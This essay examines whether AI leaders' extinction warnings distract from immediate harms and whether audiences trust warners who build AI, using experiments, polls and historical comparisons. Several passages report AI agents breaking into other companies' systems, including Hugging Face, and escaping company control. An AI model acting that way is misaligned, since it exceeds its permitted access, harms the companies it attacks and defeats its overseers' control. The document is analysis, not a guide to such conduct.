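Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public worry in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance so they could not pick whichever result looked best afterwards. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

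Hoes and Gilardi asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect participants' answers. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none.

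The participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up an outcome's likelihood with its impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

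The table shows how much the extinction headlines raised or lowered the ratings. "Unclear" marks changes that could easily be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the many hypotheses they tested.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (unclear) |
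| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (unclear) |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |

The extinction headlines made participants somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not reliably reduce worry about immediate harm, and in February they slightly increased it. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

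Only the drop of 0.42 in May favours the critics, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment. It did not recur in June, when more people took part and each rated more statements. The published June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the headlines probably did not lower that rating by more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't immediately make people care less about bias or lost jobs, but the experiments didn't test what happens after months of such headlines. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of news about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of adding a little more. They varied the subject of the headlines but didn't test whether a warning has more effect when it comes from someone who builds AI.

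A participant can also rate every danger nine out of ten, but a legislative committee has limited time, and an afternoon spent on extinction leaves less for hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that the result is evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted but leaves open what happens to funding and regulation. Hoes was more cautious than her paper's title, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

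People who want the public to act on AI have found extinction a rather weak message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built around it had not kept people involved. The Centre for Future Generations, which helped to write the paper, reports that in a test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and jobs and children did best. Warnings of extinction that move people so little are unlikely to displace worries that move them more, but the test came before Coxon's posts in the autumn of 2026.

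### Whether worries rise together

The usual reply to the critics is that worries about AI tend to rise together, because people frightened by one danger more readily believe in others. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds this plausible, since extinction is a large enough subject to bring in many smaller ones. It cites Google searches, in which interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased.

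Hoes and Gilardi's February result fits this reply, but their June results support it only weakly. The search figures are even weaker evidence, because ChatGPT could have raised interest in every kind of AI risk at once, without one worry causing another. They do make it harder to believe that extinction had taken over the public's attention by 2024.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, said after reading Hoes and Gilardi's paper that he had been wrong to think warnings about extinction distracted from present harms. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, partly because he had seen campaigners on the two issues benefit from each other's work in Washington, even though they generally didn't want to cooperate.

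### What journalists covered

Journalists wrote about extinction much less than the critics' complaints might suggest. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 16,312 articles that described at least one negative effect, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the effects into categories. An article could fall into several categories.

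| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Extinction had not crowded out coverage of jobs, privacy or discrimination. But the environment got only about a quarter as much coverage as extinction, which supports part of the critics' complaint. Outlets' political leanings may explain some of that gap, because right-leaning outlets covered extinction more than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and the environment less (0.7% against 2.4%).

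The percentages are rough. Allaham and colleagues couldn't read most of the articles they found because of paywalls and dead links, and GPT-4o put about 15% of a test sample into a plainly wrong category. The researchers also combined nearly three years of coverage, so their figures can't show whether journalists wrote less about discrimination after the extinction statement of May 2023. None of the six categories covers military use, which Shoker thinks people neglect. And counting articles gives a front-page interview with Geoffrey Hinton the same weight as a short item on an inside page.

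### What legislators took up

The warnings reached governments. According to *Big bang, low bar*, by late 2023 people were discussing extinction in the White House and Downing Street, and the President of the European Commission had raised it in the European Parliament. That November the British government held an AI Safety Summit, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe and the fourth covered harm to democracy, human rights and fairness. This is some evidence that the warnings diverted attention from other risks, although the organisers argued that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms.

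That same autumn, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill aimed at catastrophes. Swoboda and colleagues cite both examples against the critics. They also point out that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates while playing down the risks, so AI executives might have had just as much influence without mentioning extinction.

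One of the writers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, so the writers are not neutral. But their examples are on the public record, and they accept that there may be trade-offs. For example, a company could spend time removing prejudice from training data, which might do little to stop a future system from escaping control.

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 American federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including bills that never passed. They used an existing classification, in which Claude had sorted the documents by 24 kinds of risk. System security, robustness and governance received the most attention. Environmental harm, the devaluation of human effort and risks from interactions between AI systems received little. For nearly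 every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it covered it in detail.

The result for governance is doubtful, because MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which presents the same classification project, warns that the model did not handle the category "governance failure" properly. The results for the other risks only partly support the critics' complaint. Environmental harm was neglected, as they say, but the attention went mainly to the security of computer systems rather than to extinction. MIT's *Risk Subdomain* also lists the concentration of power among the least covered risks, although OpenAI's founders were worrying about an AI dictatorship in 2017. Legislators don't seem to have adopted either the insiders' list of risks or the critics'.

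Enthusiasm for AI may have taken more attention from present harms than fear did. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that reports by American states discussed AI's risks in far less depth than its benefits, such as chatbots for public services and better job matching.

These studies end too early to settle the argument about 2026. That summer and autumn, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, members of Congress proposed an emergency "kill switch" for AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a halt to its development. If legislators are neglecting other risks to focus on extinction, they probably began doing so then.

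### Where the research money went

The evidence about funding is the thinnest, and most of it goes against the critics. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a previous grant of $570,000 over five years. It also gave $1.1 million over two years to the institute Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, up from $1 million over three years in 2021. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

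These grants show that funding did not stop at once. But foundations can take many months to decide, so some of these grants may have been under way before the warnings. The grants also can't show how much the same organisations would have received if extinction had stayed out of the news.

The definition of "AI safety" could also shift funding, though less obviously. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that people often define the field as exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. A funder that accepts this definition can double its AI safety budget and give nothing to research on biased software, without deciding that bias is unimportant.

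Military AI again weakens the critics' case, because an interest in catastrophe led some organisations to pay for some research on it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists organisations that have funded research on AI and nuclear weapons, including Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on existential risk.

All these grants are tiny next to the money for building AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite $25.2 billion of investment in generative AI in 2023, nearly eight times as much as the year before. They see no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase, and think ChatGPT explains it better.

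### What each group of insiders left out

The three earlier technologies offer a longer view, since we now know more about what happened after the warnings.

| Technology | What insiders stressed | What they left out or played down | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Surprise attack and an arms race | Fallout, miners' health and reactor accidents | Linus Pauling and other scientists on fallout, after fishermen fell ill in 1954 |
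| Recombinant DNA | Escape of altered bacteria | Biological weapons, human genetic engineering and commercial use | Members of the weapons treaty in 1980; the public, on human engineering, in the late 1970s |
| Nanotechnology | Runaway replicators and misuse by governments | Toxic particles in ordinary products | The ETC Group in 2003, then the British academies |
| Advanced AI | Extinction, loss of control, and cyber or biological attacks | Bias, labour, data centres and military use | Safiya Noble, Buolamwini and Gebru from 2018; Shoker and others in 2026 |

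Warnings can push a risk out of view only if people are already discussing it. Hardly anyone was discussing the toxicity of nanoparticles in 1986, so Eric Drexler can't have distracted people from it then. But bias in AI was already a public issue when the extinction warnings became loud, so they could have diverted attention from it. The warnings about recombinant DNA could also have diverted attention from human engineering, which geneticists had been arguing about for decades. The clearest deliberate attempt to divert attention came from the atomic campaigner who asked A. J. Muste to say less about Hiroshima.

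The insiders may have preferred to focus on dangers that their own expertise could manage. This explanation fits Asilomar well, since biologists knew how to design sealed rooms and weakened bacteria but had no special ability to stop governments from making weapons. It also fits much of what AI companies propose. Their researchers can test, monitor and try to align models, but knowing how to train a model doesn't help anyone decide whether a town should accept a data centre.

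The atomic physicists are strong evidence against this idea. They proposed an international agreement as the remedy, though they had no particular skill at diplomacy. Evan Hubinger likewise warned about a danger that he said his own field had no plan to address.

Some of the neglected dangers were also easier for experts to handle than the famous ones. Chemists can test whether a particle is toxic, and Buolamwini and Gebru had measured bias in commercial software. If insiders simply favoured problems they could handle, we would expect them to have talked about these first.

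Insiders may also have found it easier to discuss accidents and enemies than what their own governments, employers or customers were doing on purpose. The atomic scientists said little about the people whom American bombs had killed, and the organisers of Asilomar set biological weapons aside. Anthropic has military customers, and *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses of Claude at the Department of War. But Drexler warned at length about governments and had nothing to gain by ignoring nanoparticles. Anthropic also quarrelled publicly with the Department of War.

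## Do outsiders believe promoters who warn?

In 1966 the American psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students a newspaper interview with a career criminal, Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano. In one version Joe argued for stricter courts and harsher sentences, and in another he argued for more lenient ones. Other students read the same arguments attributed to a respected public official. According to Aronson's textbook *The Social Animal*, Joe persuaded nobody when he argued for leniency, and even moved opinion slightly the other way, but he was as persuasive as the official when he argued for stricter courts.

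Rozenberg Quarterly's *being human chapter 8 persuasion* repeats the usual explanation that people trust speakers who seem to have nothing to gain. A chief executive who says the company's product might kill everyone should gain trust for the same reason, as long as listeners think the warning is bad for business.

### Sincere but biased

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested why this works in an experiment published in 1978. Participants read about a town in the American West whose main company was polluting a river (Wood, 1978, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*). The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers described the problem so that readers started out neutral. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of protecting the river.

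Some participants learned that the lawyer had worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. The researchers also varied the audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and people who lived off tourism. The speech was more persuasive when it went against the lawyer's background or the audience's wishes.

Participants had different reasons for discounting the predictable speeches. They thought the former environmentalist was sincere but had a slanted view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. They thought the lawyer who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear was insincere, which the researchers called a reporting bias. When neither bias could explain the speech, participants were more inclined to think the speaker was describing the river accurately.

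An AI executive can lose listeners through either bias. Listeners who think talk of extinction sells software or wins favourable laws will suspect a reporting bias, and the executive loses the advantage Joe had. Others may accept that the executive is terrified but think AI companies attract people who already believed in superhuman machines. That is a knowledge bias, and proof of sincerity can't remove it. A sceptic can accept that Jacob Coxon meant what he said and still think he spent too long among people who agreed with him.

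The effect is not completely reliable. Wood mentions a 1968 experiment in which a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but persuaded people just as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. She also suspected that an extreme claim might fail to persuade people no matter who made it, because they would look for any explanation except that it was true. Participants in the river study had no strong opinion about the river before the speech, whereas many people already have one about whether a computer program could kill them.

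### What Americans told pollsters

Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, starting the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Of those surveyed, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

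Four other polls came out over the next few weeks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that people were worried about AI but hopeful about its use in science. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll about the companies' conduct. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included questions about both human survival and the companies' leaders. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research.

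| Poll | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% said moderate or higher |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | AI acting on its own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Published 22 September | Whether AI companies had done enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worried that they had not |
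| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Speed of AI development | 64% said "too fast" |

These numbers are high partly because the questions are easy to say yes to. A person can be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely, and a "moderate" risk might mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm by themselves. Amodei and Sam Altman warn about both, but loss of control, which dominated the news that month, was the less common fear.

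In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In 1945, people believed the physicists about the bomb, but few wanted to hand it to the United Nations. In 2026, most Americans seemed to accept both the danger and some version of the remedy, though a slowdown is easier to support before anyone has explained its drawbacks.

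### How much September changed

Amodei, Altman and Coxon had an enormous audience in September, but there is little evidence that they changed many minds. The best comparison is in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which had included a question since March on whether AI was having a negative effect on society. The share of Americans who said it was rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest level so far. A three-point rise could easily be chance unless each poll included about 2,000 people or more. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

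Neither question was about extinction, so fear of extinction might have risen more. But that fear was already common. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. In May, 61% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 voters agreed with the company heads' extinction statement.

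Those three results came from a period of about four months but differ by up to 24 points, so the wording seems to matter about as much as anything that happened in the next three years. Concern probably did grow between YouGov's 46% and Quinnipiac's 73%, but people also agree more readily that AI might "threaten" human survival than that it might end it.

Even a clear jump in September would have been hard to attribute to the executives' warnings. Americans were also reading that summer about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which could reasonably have alarmed them more than a speech.

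### Afraid of AI and wary of its makers

In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, the two groups add up to 147%, so at least 47% of Americans must have been in both. Most of the people who were worried about AI therefore had little or no trust in the company leaders who are its best-known warners.

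In the Politico poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warned of human extinction really believed it, and 26% said the warnings were marketing. Taken together, the two polls imply that roughly a quarter of the public think the leaders are sincere but do not trust them much. It is reasonable to believe someone's warning about AI and still not trust that person to manage the danger.

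The Politico question, though, offered sincerity and marketing as alternatives, and people can find a speaker sincere but wrong, as participants in the river experiment did with the former environmentalist. Some of the people who said the leaders meant their warnings may likewise have thought the leaders were wrong about AI. Landymore concludes that the public is broadly "buying what AI leaders are saying", but the polls can't show that people got their fear from the leaders rather than from films, the news or using the models. Distrust of the leaders could even cause the fear, since a powerful machine is more frightening when people you don't trust control it.

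An old experiment suggests how a distrusted speaker might still persuade people. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students articles under the names of trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. One article, about whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, named J. Robert Oppenheimer as its source for some readers and the Soviet newspaper Pravda for others. At first, the untrustworthy sources persuaded students less than the trustworthy ones did. Four weeks later, the students had begun to separate the claims from their sources, and the difference had disappeared. Someone who dismissed Altman's warning in 2023 could likewise have remembered the warning and forgotten why they dismissed it. But later psychologists found this "sleeper effect" only under certain conditions, so it may not explain much about AI.

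### Changing the speaker

Researchers could test directly whether promoters are more convincing by showing people the same warning under different names. One group would be told it came from Altman, another from an employee who had resigned, and a third from a professor with no stake in AI. A fourth would read it without a name. Researchers could also tell half of each group that the speaker's company was about to sell shares, to see whether Altman lost more credibility than the professor.

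Hoes and Gilardi did not vary the speaker. Greg Kestin and Nate Soares studied only one speaker, Soares himself, who runs Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and builds no AI products. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the danger of superhuman AI, and then Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him for about 35 minutes. The audience estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, both before and after the event.

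Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, the result suggests that someone who warns doesn't have to be a promoter to persuade newcomers. It can't show whether Altman would have persuaded more or fewer.

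### What officials did with the warnings

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal became one of the first legislators to quote Altman's extinction warning to him. He read out Altman's old line that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but took it to be about unemployment, suggesting that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman did little to correct him. He talked about jobs, and when the senators later pressed him for his worst fear, he said only that the technology could go "quite wrong".

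The unusual source of the warnings impressed some senators. Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Joe Napolitano had the same advantage with the students. The advantage did not last in Washington, where critics soon asked what the companies stood to gain.

In October 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the extinction statement in a speech. He accepted the warning but didn't want to depend on the people who gave it, and said companies should not be "marking their own homework". He announced a government institute to test the companies' models. The people of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had taken much the same position on Harvard's biologists in 1976.

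President Trump dismissed the warnings and called AI doomerism a hoax, but many of his own voters disagreed. According to The Express Tribune, 60% of them saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. Trump's voters also preferred pausing AI development to continuing it, by 44% to 40%. This is striking because a president's voters usually adopt his view on a subject that most of them know little about.

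Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place", including mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and proposed a halt. These demands went beyond anything in the bill that Anthropic was circulating, so some legislators took the danger more seriously than the company's lobbyists did.

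Independent testing attracted the widest support. More than 100 AI experts signed a letter in September saying that OpenAI and Anthropic needed independent safety evaluators, according to International Business Times. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of Americans wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Even Trump's White House got the companies to promise independent audits. The Express Tribune also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create their own standards body. Its standards might not be as independent as the public wanted.

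Testing appeals, with good reason, to people who distrust the companies, because an outside evaluator can check whether a model escapes from a test environment without having to decide whether Altman is frightened.

### False alarms

A warning that seems not to come true can make people ignore the next one. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found this in a 2009 study of American tornadoes. Roughly three-quarters of official tornado warnings in the years they studied were false alarms, and tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

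People in Oklahoma hear enough tornado warnings to learn how often the warnings are right. Nobody can learn that about warnings of extinction, so people judge AI companies on their smaller warnings. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 looked exaggerated within a year, and anyone who remembered that had some reason to doubt Anthropic's better-founded warning about Claude Mythos in 2026.

People can also easily mistake a reasonable warning for a false alarm. If Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction is not far above 10%, for example, he expects us to survive the decade, so our survival to 2036 would not refute him.

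Suppose that one expert gives a 20% chance of catastrophe per decade, another gives 1%, and you find them equally believable. The pessimist gave a quiet decade an 80% chance and the optimist gave it 99%, so after one quiet decade your confidence in the pessimist should fall only from 50% to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.99), or about 45%. Bringing it below 10% would take more than a century without a catastrophe, and most people would stop listening long before that. This should make warners uncomfortable, because they can't expect the public to wait a century to find out whether they were wrong.

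People who issue warnings also point out that a precaution can remove the evidence that it was needed. The best-known example is the millennium bug. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, and many people feared that computers would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people decided that the computer industry, which had charged for the repairs, had made up the problem. The programmers replied that their repairs had prevented the failures.

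Programmers fixed real faults before Y2K, but much of the money was probably wasted. The economist John Quiggin observed that countries that had spent much less on repairs also had few serious failures. Looking at what happened to those who skipped a precaution can help show whether it was needed.

One way to test a warning is to check whether the harm occurs when the precaution isn't taken. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 does rather badly on this test. Outsiders published a copy before OpenAI's delay ended, so the delay can't explain why OpenAI found so little misuse. The test is harder to apply to recombinant DNA, since nearly every laboratory observed the 1974 halt. Warnings of human extinction can't be tested this way because there is no comparison case.

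A company that says "nothing happened because we were careful" may be right, but it could say this no matter how much danger there had been. The claim is more believable if the company announces beforehand what it expects to happen without the precaution, and lets someone else check. Near misses also provide evidence of danger. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents could get out of a company's control, which people previously had to take on trust, though it did not come close to killing anyone.

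### Warning while building

Altman told a conference in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great ...". Capital Brief's opinion piece *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* calls the remark unwise, even as a joke. It complains that AI's founders have told the public for years that their product might replace or destroy people, and now seem baffled when the public believes them.

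Many listeners draw the opposite conclusion, that the founders can't mean what they say, because anyone who did would stop. The founders answer that somebody worse would build AI instead. That might be true, but it needs more explanation than the fact that they are still building it. Accepting it also requires trusting the founders' judgement of their rivals, which is hard for the 74% who have little or no trust in the founders.

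Research on climate scientists suggests that this kind of inconsistency does weaken a warning. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber (2016) told participants about a researcher who advised people to use less energy. When the researcher had a large carbon footprint, participants found the advice less credible and were less willing to follow it. That is a poor reason to reject the advice, since a scientist's flights have no bearing on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet. Similarly, OpenAI's product launches reveal nothing about whether a future model will obey us, but they do give some indication of how frightened OpenAI's leaders are, and a listener who can't judge the technical arguments may have little else to go on.

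In a 2019 follow-up, Attari and colleagues found that scientists could win back much of their credibility by cutting their own emissions. OpenAI and Anthropic did something comparable when they paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. In the Quinnipiac poll published about a month later, nearly three-quarters of Americans still had little or no trust in AI's leaders. Both pauses were partial, though, and many respondents had probably never heard of them.
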